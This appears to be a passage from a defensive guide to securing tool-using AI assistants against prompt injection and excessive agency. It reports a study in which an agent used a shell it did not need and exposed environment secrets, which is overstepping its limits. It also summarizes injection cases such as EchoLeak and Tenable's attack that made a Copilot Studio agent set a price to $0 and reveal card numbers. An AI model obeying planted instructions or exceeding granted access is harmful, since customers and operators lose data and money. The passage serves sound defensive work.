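Model makers use the instruction-hierarchy training described earlier to reduce the problem. A training example might pair a request for a summary with a document containing an instruction to send an email instead. In preference optimization, the developer uses a good and a bad answer to the same input to adjust the model so that the good answer becomes more likely. Here the good answer summarizes the document and the bad one sends the email.

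This training changes how the model tends to respond, including to wordings it has not seen before, but does not remove the planted instruction from its input. Jia and colleagues also found that models with extra training against malicious tools often became worse at choosing harmless ones, perhaps because they had become overly cautious.

An injection classifier works outside the assistant's model. It is usually a smaller model that estimates whether incoming content contains an attack. If it flags one, the orchestrator can remove the content or stop. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's injection classifier.

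Classifiers also have trouble when attacks are rare. Suppose the lamp shop receives 2,000 form entries a day and two are hostile. A classifier that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest entries will flag about two attacks and 20 honest entries, so fewer than one in ten warnings is real. The shop can make the classifier less sensitive, but then it misses more attacks.

Combining defenses helps, and Alpay and Alpay give a formula for how much. Let q be the probability that a filter leaves the planted instruction visible, and p the probability that the model then proposes the forbidden action. Let δ be the highest probability that it does so even after the filter has removed the instruction. If a final check misses at most a share r of forbidden proposals, then

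risk of a forbidden action ≤ r × (q × p + (1 − q) × δ)

Suppose the filter misses 10% of planted instructions, the model follows 20% of those it sees, and the final check misses 5% of the forbidden calls. If δ is close to zero, the risk per attack is at most 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05, or 0.1%, even though no single defense is very good.

However, this estimate is accurate only if the probabilities match the attacks that actually arrive. An attacker who finds wording that always passes the filter raises q from 0.10 to 1, which raises the risk tenfold to 1%. If the final check is another language model, the same wording may fool it too. Wording has no such effect on code that compares the customer number in the call with the one in the inquiry. The section on isolation covers designs that rely on such code.

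### Attackers who adapt

A defense can do well in tests because nobody designed the test attacks to beat it. An adaptive attacker studies the defense and changes the attack until it works. Hu and colleagues note that filters for tool descriptions are often vulnerable to adaptive attacks, and cite *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Nasr and others, among their evidence. AgentDojo, an early test environment for agents that encounter planted instructions while doing tasks, is useful as history, but scores from its first years reflect old models and the attacks of the time.

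EchoLeak's email was written to get past Microsoft's classifier, and Radware's second ChatGPT attack got around a rule that OpenAI had added because of the first. ContextLeak automates the search for a working attack, which a human attacker would otherwise do by hand.

Defenders can reasonably reply that a researcher with unlimited attempts and immediate results has advantages that the attacker at the lamp shop lacks. If nothing reaches his server, the attacker can't tell whether Ines asked about his inquiry, whether a filter removed his paragraph, or how close the model came to following it. A filter that researchers can eventually beat may therefore still stop most attacks that arrive through the form.

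That reply is weaker when the product is widely available, because the attacker can open his own account, set up the same assistant and practice on it until an attack works. Jia and colleagues assumed an attacker with ordinary access to his own copy of the agent but no access to the victim's. Practice helps less if the shop has added its own checks, since he can't copy those.

For the same reason, a success rate means little unless we know the attacker's budget and which safeguards were active. The success rate for planted instructions in the 2025 competition described earlier comes from people competing for prizes against models that are now old. OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is much newer, but it covers direct attacks by an automated attacker, so it is weak evidence of how the model handles a hostile form that arrives as a tool result.

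### One attempt and many

Even an accurate rate for one attempt understates the danger from an attacker who keeps trying. Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds. It fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all k of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, or (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

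With p = 1% and k = 100, this gives the 63% mentioned earlier. The table shows how the result changes with p and k.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If a defense makes each attempt ten times less likely to work, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. That helps if each attempt takes a lot of work, but submitting a web form takes almost none. Willison therefore says that in application security "99% is a failing grade".

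For planted text, k is the number of times the model reads a hostile entry, which may differ from the number the attacker submits. If Ines asks the assistant about only a few inquiries a week, it never reads most of the attacker's forms. If the shop has the assistant summarize every inquiry automatically, each form he submits adds to k.

Attempts are often not independent, so estimates that assume independence can be too high or too low. Suppose an attack never works on half of all assistants and works 2% of the time on the other half. The average success rate is 1%, and independence would predict a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. On a randomly chosen assistant, the chance is only 43%, because repeating the attack doesn't help against the resistant half. The Claude Opus 4.5 results described earlier show this pattern, with success rates close to what independence predicts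 for ten attempts but far below it for 100.

If the attacker improves his text after each failure, later attempts are more likely to work than the first, so a formula based on the first attempt gives too low a number. The shop can learn too, for example by blocking a sender after it notices one hostile form.

Attempts against different companies may also not be independent, such as when an attacker sends the same text to 100 companies that use the same product. If the text fails against that product, all 100 may be safe, so the chance that at least one company is harmed is lower than the formula suggests. But if the text works, it may work at most of them before the vendor can release a patch.

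## Permission design for tools

In the wholesale example, the attacker's paragraph could expose customer records because the assistant ran its calls with Ines's access. If the tool had been able to read only the inquiry she opened, the paragraph would have exposed nothing. Developers can limit what a misled model can do by restricting its tools, without having to predict the attack.

### Whose authority a tool uses

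get_order has to log in to the order database under some account. It can use a shared service account, which belongs to the software and stays the same whoever is chatting. The lamp shop used one for Maya's refund. An assistant can also use the account of the employee who built it, whom Microsoft calls the "maker". Or the current user can delegate authority to the assistant, so that each call runs with that user's permissions.

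| Credential | What an attacker gains by misleading the assistant | Legitimate work that suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | Everything the account can do, for every customer | Little, though the logs may not show which user was behind a change |
| Maker's account | Everything the maker can do through that connection | Little at first, but the assistant may fail when the maker leaves |
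| Authority delegated by the current user | What that user can do | Background jobs, help for people who cannot log in, and tasks for which users have no access of their own |

*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes a company assistant that runs on shared credentials. An employee who has no access to a code repository can ask the assistant to fetch the code, and so can a criminal who has taken over that employee's account. This can happen without a software bug. A shared account can still be safe if code checks the user before every call, as the lamp shop's access check does. But omitting the check from one tool exposes all customers, as the missing address comparison did at Instagram.

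Maker credentials are common in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building assistants without writing code. Microsoft's *Copilot Studio agent security* (2026) lists them among ten mistakes that the company's security staff see in organizations. Every user of such an assistant inherits the maker's permissions, which can grow even if nobody changes the assistant. If Ines builds one on her own database account and the shop later lets her edit prices, the assistant's credential will allow that too.

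Some useful work depends on letting a tool run with its maker's credentials. Duffy (2026) wrote on a Microsoft forum that colleagues needed answers from ServiceNow data through an assistant, and that Duffy's own read access was enough. Switching the tool to maker credentials solved the problem. A service account that could read only the necessary tables would have served those colleagues without giving them access to everything Duffy could see, but somebody would have had to request it and set it up.

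Delegation gives the attacker the least access. It stops Victor from reading Maya's order even if the model tries to fetch it. But it would not have protected the records in the wholesale example, because Ines was entitled to read them.

### Delegation by token exchange

OAuth is a standard that lets a user authorize one program to act on another system without giving it a password. The program receives a token, which is valid for a limited time and for certain permissions, called scopes. Token exchange is an extension in which a program trades one token for another that fits the next system. In the lamp shop, it could work like this:

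1. Maya logs in, and the shop's login server issues a token for customer 2093 that is valid for the chat.
2. The model proposes a get_order call. The orchestrator sends Maya's token to the login server, proves its own identity, and asks for a token that can read orders.
3. The login server checks both identities and whether the assistant may request that scope. It issues a new token that names Maya as the user, the assistant as the program acting for her, and the order service as the only valid recipient. The token expires after five minutes.
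4. The orchestrator sends the call to the order service with the new token. The service checks the signature, recipient, scope and expiry time, and returns order 4417 only if it belongs to customer 2093.

The model never receives either token. Someone who stole the second one could read Maya's orders for five minutes, but the account service would reject it because it names a different recipient. The logs would show both Maya and the assistant. Some exchanges produce a token that names only the user, so the receiving service can't distinguish Maya's own actions from those the assistant took for her.

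The comparison at the end of step 4 is easy to leave out. A scope such as "read orders" limits the kind of action but does not specify whose orders. If the order service checks only the token's validity, any customer can read every order.

Delegation also stops at services where the user has no account. The payment company does business with the shop, not with Maya, so the final request must use the shop's own key. The shop can give that key to a small refund service, which accepts Maya's delegated token, checks that the order is hers and the amount is right, and only then contacts the payment company.

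Goel points out that scoped and delegated tokens require infrastructure to manage them and can complicate work when the scopes are narrow.

### A travel agent that let customers set the price

In *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), Tenable, a company that sells protection for AI systems, describes attacking a travel agent it had built in Copilot Studio. The agent booked trips, sent summaries and edited reservations. Tenable gave it a SharePoint file of invented customers and credit card numbers and instructed it to behave restrictively.

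For the summaries, Tenable had chosen an action called "get item" instead of "get items" so that customers could see only one reservation at a time. But when a researcher simply asked for reservations 23 to 25, the agent ran the action three times and returned the card details for all three. Each call was limited to one record, but nothing limited the number of calls or checked who owned the reservations.

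The agent's "update item" action let customers change their dates or number of guests, but it could also write to the price field. The researchers used a prompt injection to make the agent change a price from $1,000 to $0.

Tenable used fake data and its own staff configured the agent, so the demonstration shows that such a mistake is possible and easy to exploit, but not how many companies have made it. The mistake is a natural one, since the builder thought of the tool as a way to change the dates, while the action behind it could write to any field of the record.

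Tenable does not say whose credentials the agent used. According to Microsoft's documentation, an agent using end-user credentials can't do anything the user lacks permission to do. This could have protected other customers' reservations if SharePoint limited each customer to their own. It would not necessarily have protected the price, because a customer who is allowed to edit a reservation record can change its price unless the company restricts that field separately. Tenable therefore recommends limiting write access to specific fields or values, even if a company has to split up its data stores to do so.

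A builder using Copilot Studio should check which credentials each tool uses instead of relying on the default, because Microsoft's accounts of the default seem to differ. In its guide to Copilot Studio's security scan, Microsoft gives end-user credentials as the default for connectors and flows, which link an agent to other services, and the scan warns a maker who changes this. In its documentation on maker credentials, Microsoft cautions that both maker and end-user credentials are enabled by default, but this describes the choices an administrator leaves open, not the setting a maker starts with. In its security post, however, Microsoft says maker credentials are the default for certain tools.

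Administrators can forbid maker credentials, but this control is off by default. Microsoft planned to release such a control on October 30, 2025, according to a notice reposted on itelio's website, but a later notice that itelio reposted gives the date as August 25, 2026.

### Too many functions, too much access, too little supervision

OWASP divides the causes of excessive agency into functionality, permissions and autonomy. Tenable's travel agent had too much of all three.

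| Kind of excess | In Tenable's agent | A change that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | The edit tool could write the price | A tool that accepts only dates and a number of guests |
| Permissions | The agent could reach every reservation and card number | Access to the current customer's reservations, with card data stored elsewhere |
| Autonomy | A price change took effect without further approval | Approval by a person for any change to a price |

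Functionality is what a tool's code lets the model do. In one OWASP example of excess functionality, a developer needs a tool to read documents but installs one that can also modify and delete them. In another, a team tries a tool during development and replaces it, but never removes the old one from the assistant. The ServiceNow example agent that could create records in any table had the same problem on a larger scale.

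A tool's permissions are whatever the receiving system allows its credential to do. A tool may offer only read functions but log in to the database with an account that can also insert, change and delete records. If an attacker gets a write command through the tool, the database will run it. The account therefore still needs to be restricted even after the write functions are removed from the tool.

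Autonomy is the freedom to carry out a high-impact action without independent approval. Human approval is the usual remedy.

OWASP uses the example of an assistant that summarizes email to show how the remedies overlap. An attacker plants a message instructing the assistant to search the mailbox and forward what it finds. The company could prevent this by installing a tool that can't send mail, giving the tool a read-only credential, or having the user press "send" on each message. Using two of these would protect the company even if it configured one incorrectly.

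### Rebuilding the tool that changes an email address

The lamp shop can rebuild change_email, its most dangerous tool, in four steps.

| Version | What the model supplies | Attack that the latest change stops |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Any account and any address | None |
| Account taken from the session | Any address | A customer names somebody else's account |
| Restricted values | A choice among the customer's confirmed addresses | Planted text supplies the attacker's address |
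| Limits on use | The same choice | An address change followed at once by a reset, and takeovers in bulk |
| Authorization in the account service | The same choice | A call that bypasses the assistant |

In the original version, Victor can type Maya's customer number and his own address. A model that follows its instructions might refuse, but nothing else would stop the change.

In the next version, the developer deletes the account argument, and the orchestrator takes the customer number from the login session. Victor can still mention Maya's number, but the model has no field to put it in. Someone who isn't logged in can't use the tool, so if Maya is locked out, she needs a separate recovery process that requires better evidence than a chat message.

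The tool is still open to indirect injection. If a stranger's gift message tells the assistant to replace the email address while Maya is logged in, the tool changes her account because the session correctly identifies her. The developer therefore stops the tool from accepting an address as free text. Maya adds new addresses on the account settings page, where she must re-enter her password and click a link sent to the new address. The assistant can only switch between addresses she has already confirmed, by passing a number such as 1 or 2, so it can't switch to the attacker's address.

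The password matters more than the link, because a link sent to a new address shows only that the requester can read mail there, as the Instagram attacker could.

The tool allows one address change per account every 30 days. The shop notifies the old address and sends no reset link through the assistant for three days after the change, so Maya has time to object. The assistant can also make at most 20 changes a day across the whole shop. If an unknown flaw stayed open for 44 days, as Meta's did, attackers could change at most 880 accounts. OWASP classes rate limits as a way to reduce damage rather than prevent it. An attacker with 20 accounts could use up the daily limit and block everyone else, but the shop can limit the disruption by sending excess requests to staff.

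All these rules are still in the assistant's code, so anyone who reaches the account service by another route, such as through a second assistant or an old script, can avoid them. In the last version, the account service itself requires a delegated token for the customer whose address is about to change, and it enforces the list of confirmed addresses and the limits. Security engineers call this complete mediation, which means that every request is checked wherever it comes from, including direct calls from scripts, which the Telegram channels claimed still worked against Meta.

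A thief who knows Maya's password can still log in, add his own address and ask the assistant to switch to it. He could do the same without the assistant, so the redesigned chat is no more dangerous than the rest of the website. Protecting against stolen passwords requires a separate measure, such as two-factor authentication.

### Capabilities

Taking the customer number from the session is a small version of the remedy Hardy wanted for the Tymshare compiler. That remedy was the capability, which both identifies an object and authorizes its holder to use it.

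Under this scheme, Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file. A customer who wanted debugging output would supply a capability for the file that should receive it. The compiler would write to each file using the capability for it, and the system would not have to look up names or consult a list of permissions. A customer without access to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it, even if they knew the file's name.

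Hardy found the alternative to capabilities hard to maintain. Each new clause that let programs open files in some situation created security holes in previously safe programs, and each restriction broke working ones. The last time he wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained 14 logical "ands" and "ors". He had feared that capabilities would fill most of a system's storage, but he reports that systems built on them were usually smaller because capabilities replaced so many special mechanisms. Hardy worked for the company that sold such a system, KeyKOS, so his account is partly promotional. He also warned that adding capabilities to a traditional system sometimes combined the disadvantages of both.

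The lamp shop can use the idea without replacing its operating system. When Maya opens the chat, the server creates a handle that permits one refund of up to $38 on order 4417 within the next hour. The orchestrator keeps the handle and describes it to the model as "refund option A". The model can invoke option A, but can't apply it to another order or a larger amount. The delegated token described above is broader because it identifies only Maya, and the order service must work out which orders are hers.

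The handle has to stay out of the model's input. Anyone who holds a capability can use it, so if planted text got the model to copy the handle into an email, the recipient could issue the refund.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, prove that capability systems and ordinary access control are fundamentally different, and formally define what it means for a program to be free of confused deputy attacks. They relate this definition to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted data can influence trusted actions. This matters for language models because capabilities stop an outsider from naming an object the assistant shouldn't reach, but untrusted text can still influence which of the permitted objects the model uses. For example, if Ines's assistant holds capabilities for two customers' records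 because she needs both, a planted sentence can still lead the model to use the wrong one.

### Policy languages

Code for one tool can't easily express rules about several tools, and rules scattered across many tools are hard to review. A policy language lets a company write all its rules in one place and have software evaluate them before each tool call.

*Progent* (2025) is a system of this kind. Its rules allow or block a tool call based on conditions such as the values of the call's arguments, and can specify a fallback for blocked calls. A rule for the lamp shop might allow issue_refund for amounts up to $50 and send larger requests to staff. Developers can install Progent by wrapping each tool in a function that checks the rules, or by routing the agent's traffic to the model through a proxy.

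Progent can also have a language model write rules for each request. If Maya asks where her lamp is, the model might allow get_order and forbid all other tools. This follows the principle of least privilege, which gives each component only the access its task needs. As the task proceeds, a model examines the results of tool calls and decides whether the rules need to change.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that a hostile instruction in a tool result may cause the update mechanism to relax the restrictions. A company can avoid this by setting the rules for privileged tools in advance and allowing the model only to tighten them. The paper also notes that Progent examines tool calls and does nothing about attacks on the text of the assistant's replies.

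It also stresses that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when they write them. Progent includes programs that check the rules for type errors and overlapping conditions, but these checks can't detect a valid rule with the wrong value, such as the lamp shop's $50 limit that should have been $20.

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) inspects a tool before the company installs it. It collects four kinds of evidence: the tool's description, the operating-system functions the tool uses when it runs, its effects in a simulated environment, and its source code. It turns this evidence into simple facts, such as "this tool has network access", and applies logical rules to them. One example rule rejects any tool that can both run shell commands and use the network. The software then rejects the tool, admits it with restrictions or a warning,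 or admits it freely.

They tested the inspection on eight harmless tools and eight malicious versions of real ones. The malicious versions kept the original descriptions.

| Evidence used | Malicious tools rejected (of 8) | Harmless tools rejected (of 8) | Harmless tools restricted (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Plus operating-system activity | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| Plus effects in simulation | 6 | 0 | 8 |
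| Plus source code | 7 | 2 | 6 |

Adding source code to the evidence helped the rules catch one more malicious tool but also led them to reject two harmless ones with powerful features, including a terminal controller that could run programs and capture the screen. The rules never admitted a harmless tool without restrictions. With only 16 tools, each one changes the accuracy by about six percentage points, so these figures are best treated as an illustration of the tradeoff.

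ToolGuardian's other part checks calls while the assistant works, including combinations of calls. In one example, an agent is allowed to query a database and to update a GitHub project. The software blocks the update if it follows the query, since database records could end up on an outside service. In the lamp shop, a similar rule could block send_reset_link after change_email, even if the shop permits each call separately.

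Ravindran and Deochake implemented these runtime rules as logical statements, as Python code and as instructions to a language model. All three versions decided all 20 test scenarios correctly. The researchers designed the scenarios together with the rules, so this result shows that the software implements the rules as intended, but is little evidence of how it would handle cases nobody anticipated.

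Without its rules about combinations, the Python version wrongly allowed four of the eight multi-step scenarios, though it got all 12 single-step scenarios right. Given the same facts but no explicit rules, the language model got five of the 20 scenarios wrong, mostly by blocking legitimate work. The model could apply a written policy but was less reliable at supplying the missing parts.

In *Agentao*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) design the software that runs an agent so that the model proposes an action and the host program authorizes it. The software also records events so that engineers can reconstruct a failure. They do not claim formal guarantees of safety.

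### How often tools have too much power

Goel measured what an agent does when it has more power than its task requires. He gave an agent running on GPT-5.1 five tools: reading files, writing files, running shell commands, sending web requests and running automated pipelines. One scenario required only the file tools, but the agent used the shell in four of ten runs. In all ten runs of a second scenario, the agent accessed secrets available in its environment, and in all ten runs of a third, pipeline scripts sent secrets out.

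Unnecessary shell use in four of ten runs is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Goel also built the scenarios to bring out these failures. Still, the result is a reason not to give an assistant a powerful tool assuming it will use the tool only when necessary.

Evidence on how many companies have over-privileged assistants is weaker. Microsoft based its list of ten mistakes on what its staff see repeatedly, but it gives no counts. In its invented example, a support worker connects a help-desk agent to a customer database and then opens it to colleagues without authentication. That agent has more than half of the ten mistakes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that excessive agency rose from sixth to third in OWASP's 2026 list because practitioners thought the threat had grown considerably. Neither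 source measures the share of deployed assistants with more access than they need.

A company can find permissions that its assistants don't use by comparing each credential's permissions with the calls in its logs. Microsoft provides searches that find agents no one has used for 30 days, actions that an agent never uses, and published agents that run on maker credentials. Unused permissions are a good place to begin a review, though some may still be needed for tasks that come up only once a year.

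### What narrow permissions cost

Narrow permissions can break work that people depend on. Microsoft warns that when an administrator forbids maker credentials, all tools in the affected agents immediately require the current user to log in. Agents that run on a schedule or in the background then fail, because no user is there to log in. Tools also can't use user authentication in every channel. According to Microsoft's documentation, it works on a company's own website and in Teams, for example, but not in a mobile app.

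The rules also need upkeep. A new product, refund policy or kind of customer may require a new rule, and Hardy's requirements for opening a file show how complicated such rules can become. Ravindran and Deochake found that their logical rules took negligible computing time to run, and that most of the effort went into designing the rules, their exceptions and the tests. If the company neglects this work, employees who can't do their jobs will look for a way around the restrictions, and the easiest one may be a maker's account with far more access than they need.

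The objection is a strong argument against applying the same strict rules everywhere. Microsoft itself considers maker credentials acceptable for low-risk uses such as checking the weather or finding a support team's phone number. In the lamp shop, search_help reads public pages and needs no delegation, so tight limits on it would take effort without protecting anything.

The objection to restricting change_email is much weaker. Customers rarely change their address, so few will notice a waiting period, while a single flaw in the unrestricted tool puts every account at risk. Refunds are an intermediate case. The shop could let the assistant issue small refunds automatically and accept some fraud, because its maximum loss is the limit on each refund multiplied by the number of refunds it allows.

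Background work does not require broad access either. If the shop wants summaries of wholesale inquiries by morning, it can run the job under a service account that can read the inquiries and write summaries but cannot access customer records or send email. A hostile inquiry could still lead to a misleading summary, but it could not make the job look up a customer.

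## Confirmation before a consequential action

Even with narrow permissions, the assistant can still take some actions that could do harm, such as changing the logged-in user's email address. The system can ask a person to approve such an action before the assistant takes it. How well this works depends on who is asked, what they are shown and how their answer gets back to the system.

### What a confirmation must establish

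Banks faced this problem long before chat assistants existed. OWASP's *Transaction Authorization Cheat Sheet*, a developer guide, recommends a principle called "What You See Is What You Sign", under which a user approving a transfer must see the important data, such as the amount and the receiving account. The *Transaction Confirmation White Paper* (2020) from the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, describes a service that sends the user its own version of the transaction details, then collects a response for that one transaction.

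A confirmation for an assistant has three requirements:

1. The right person answers, meaning the one whose account or money is at risk.
2. That person sees the actual action, with the arguments the tool will receive.
3. The answer comes through a channel the attacker does not control. If the chat can't control the channel either, as with a registered phone, this is out-of-band confirmation.

A "yes" typed into the chat can fail all three. Suppose the lamp shop's assistant writes, "Shall I update your contact details?", somebody types "yes", and the model calls change_email. The person who made the request also approved it, so a thief in Maya's account would approve his own request, as Costello did at ServiceNow. The question did not include the new address, and nothing forces the model's call to match its wording. The answer is also more text in a conversation that planted instructions may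 already have influenced.

The model may also treat a user's "yes" to one action as approval for another. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports this error in a classifier that reviews the actions of the company's coding agent. When the classifier let a dangerous action through, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said or approved earlier as consent to that action.

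Asking for confirmation in the chat still helps catch honest misunderstandings, for example when Maya has two lamps on order and the assistant picks the wrong one.

### Four ways to ask

| Method | Changing an email address | Issuing a refund |
|---|---|---|
| Question in the chat | Catches misunderstandings, but a thief can answer it | Catches the wrong order, but a dishonest customer can answer it |
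| Dialog drawn by the application | Shows the owner a change that planted text caused, but a thief using her session can approve it | Shows the real amount and order, but doesn't test the customer's story |
| Request to the existing address or device | Stops a thief who controls only the chat | Stops a thief, but not a customer who lies |
| Review by an employee | Can catch an odd request, but the employee needs evidence of identity | Lets the shop decide about its own money |

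To show a confirmation dialog, the orchestrator holds the proposed call, and ordinary code copies the arguments into a fixed form that shows the old address, the new address and the account. The model writes none of the form. If a stranger's gift message caused the call, Maya has a chance to notice an address she doesn't recognize.

A thief who knows the customer's password sees the same dialog and clicks "approve". The shop can therefore send the request to her current address or registered phone. When a customer changes the phone number that receives approval codes, OWASP likewise recommends sending a code to the current number. A code sent to the new address would not stop the thief, as the Instagram attacks showed. Notifying the customer after the change is weaker than asking for approval, but it lets her object.

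The right person to confirm a refund may not be the customer who requests it. Victor would confirm his false damage claim from any device, because the money at risk belongs to the shop. An employee has to decide, using the order, delivery date, amount and earlier refunds in the shop's records. If the employee sees only the model's summary of the chat, it may present Victor's story as established fact.

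The approval must also apply to the exact call that runs. Following OWASP's advice, the shop could do this in four steps:

1. The server stores the proposed call with its arguments.
2. Code builds the approval request from the stored call.
3. The person approves with a code that works once, for that call only, and expires after a few minutes.
4. Just before running the tool, the server compares the call with the stored version and cancels the approval if anything has changed.

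Without the last step, something could alter the amount or address between approval and execution. Approval requests can themselves be misleading.

### When the registered channel is lost

A request sent to Maya's old address won't help if she has lost access to it. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US standards agency, cover people who log in to government systems, but a shop can use ideas from them too. NIST recognizes four recovery methods: a code the user previously saved, a code sent to a recovery address already on the account, a code sent to a trusted contact the user chose in advance, and a repeat of the original identity check. The lamp shop never checked Maya's identity documents, so it has nothing to compare a passport with. She needs to have set up one of the other three methods beforehand.

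If she didn't, the shop could instead announce the change to every address and device on the account, wait seven days and proceed only if nobody objects. NIST accepts that recovery may involve long waits. It also requires a notice of every recovery, with instructions and contact details for anyone who disputes it.

The shop then has to interpret silence. Suppose every honest owner who has lost her old address stays silent, and 20% of theft victims do too because they miss the notice. Silence then multiplies the odds that the requester is honest by 1/0.20, or five. That is far better evidence than the matching location discussed earlier, but one theft in five would still succeed. The risk is higher for abandoned accounts because nobody may be reading the notices. A thief who controls the old mailbox can also object to an honest recovery, so staff have to settle disputes.

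Because some thefts will get through, the shop should make the change easy to reverse. It can keep the old email address on file for a month and let whoever reads mail there restore it. That returns the account but doesn't undo what the thief read or ordered in the meantime. During that month, the shop could also hide past delivery addresses and require the customer to enter card details again.

Refunds are easier to delay. The shop can hold a refund for a day before it contacts the payment company, and cancel it at no cost if something looks wrong. Once the money has gone, the shop may need the customer's cooperation to get it back.

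### Whether people read what they approve

Most evidence about approvals comes from coding agents, which ask for approval often. Anthropic's post on building auto mode reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These are the vendor's own figures, and they don't prove that users are careless, since most commands are harmless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which can't get tired, approves about 99% of the actions it examines, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026).

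A better test is to insert a bad request and measure how many people refuse it. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue. But the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also used the result to justify a product change.

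Independent experiments found more refusals. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny an agent's actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user allows only summary totals to go to an auditor, but the agent built the attached file from the raw invoices. Each group of 20 volunteers saw a different kind of approval request.

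| What the request showed | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The gap between the last two rows could be due to chance, and the study was exploratory. When people saw only the exact arguments, they still approved more than four in ten forbidden actions, because many of the violations depended on earlier steps. An application-drawn dialog has the same limit, so for a refund it should also show how much the customer has already received.

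Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who did not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. People who had to approve every action accepted 40% of the prompts for those seven. The figure was 46% when a model handled some actions automatically, and 67% when people first set their own rules for types of action. The group with the most prompts was the most careful, so fatigue may not matter much in a session this short. Some approvals were reasonable; for example, nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

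People who aren't asked to approve anything notice even less. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents that an attacker had compromised. With a disclaimer at the start, 8.6% reported something unusual or were unsure, compared with 20.0% with a constant reminder and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted their work. The paper gives conflicting group sizes, so the differences between groups are less certain than the low rates overall.

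Frequent prompts also lead people to switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not explain what the command would do. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that prompts make clear whether an action can be undone, and that software not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue.

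### Vendors turn to automatic approval

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automatic review that they could barely inspect or control. Vendors have been moving toward automatic review. OpenAI released automatic review for its coding agent Codex in April. Anthropic introduced auto mode in March (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and made it the default for new sessions on most of its paid plans from August 14. On October 22, it announced that most Claude apps would follow the next week.

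OpenAI and Anthropic both publish favorable figures about their own products. OpenAI reports that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test where people refused 13.6%. An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Anthropic's agent had gone too far, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who carefully reviews every action, and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands, and warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee.

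These results don't transfer well to a help desk. Both reviewers treat the user's messages as evidence of what the user has authorized, which makes sense when developers run an agent on their own machines. In the lamp shop, the user may be a thief who explicitly asks for a new email address. An automatic reviewer could still block an email change when Maya has asked only about a delivery, but it can't tell from the chat whether the user is Maya.

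### Which actions need confirmation

It is tempting to require confirmation for everything uncertain. The people in Yan's study who set their own rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140, then approved most of the overreach that reached them. The shop should instead ask rarely, and set the rule in code so that the model can't waive it. The rule has four parts, and the first that applies decides:

1. If the action affects an account that the person has not proved is theirs, nothing they type can approve it. The owner must approve through a registered channel or complete the recovery process.
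2. If the action changes who controls an account, or can't be undone, the owner approves it out of band and the shop sends notices to the existing addresses.
3. If the value exceeds a set limit, whoever would bear the loss approves it.
4. Otherwise, the assistant acts without asking, records the action and tells the customer how to reverse it.

| Request | Deciding factor | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|
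| Email change by a locked-out customer | Ownership unproven | Recovery process, with a wait and notices if evidence is weak |
| Switch to another confirmed address | Control of the account | Approval from the current address or device |
| $900 refund on a wholesale order | Value, at the shop's expense | Employee |
| $38 refund to the original card | Low value | None, within the refund limits |

The access check protects private data better than a confirmation prompt does. Although a disclosure can't be undone, asking Maya to approve every look at her own order would only teach her to click "yes".

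The shop can estimate the limit for refunds. Let f be the share of claims that are false, d the share of those that an employee would catch, A the amount and C the cost of a review. A review pays for itself when

f × d × A > C

If 2% of claims are false, employees catch half of them, and a review costs $2 of staff time, reviews save money only on refunds above a limit of $2 / (0.02 × 0.5), or $200. Reviewing Maya's $38 refund would cost more than it saves. But Victor can learn the limit and make several claims just below it, so the shop should apply it to each customer's total over a year.

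## Designs that keep untrusted text away from privileged actions

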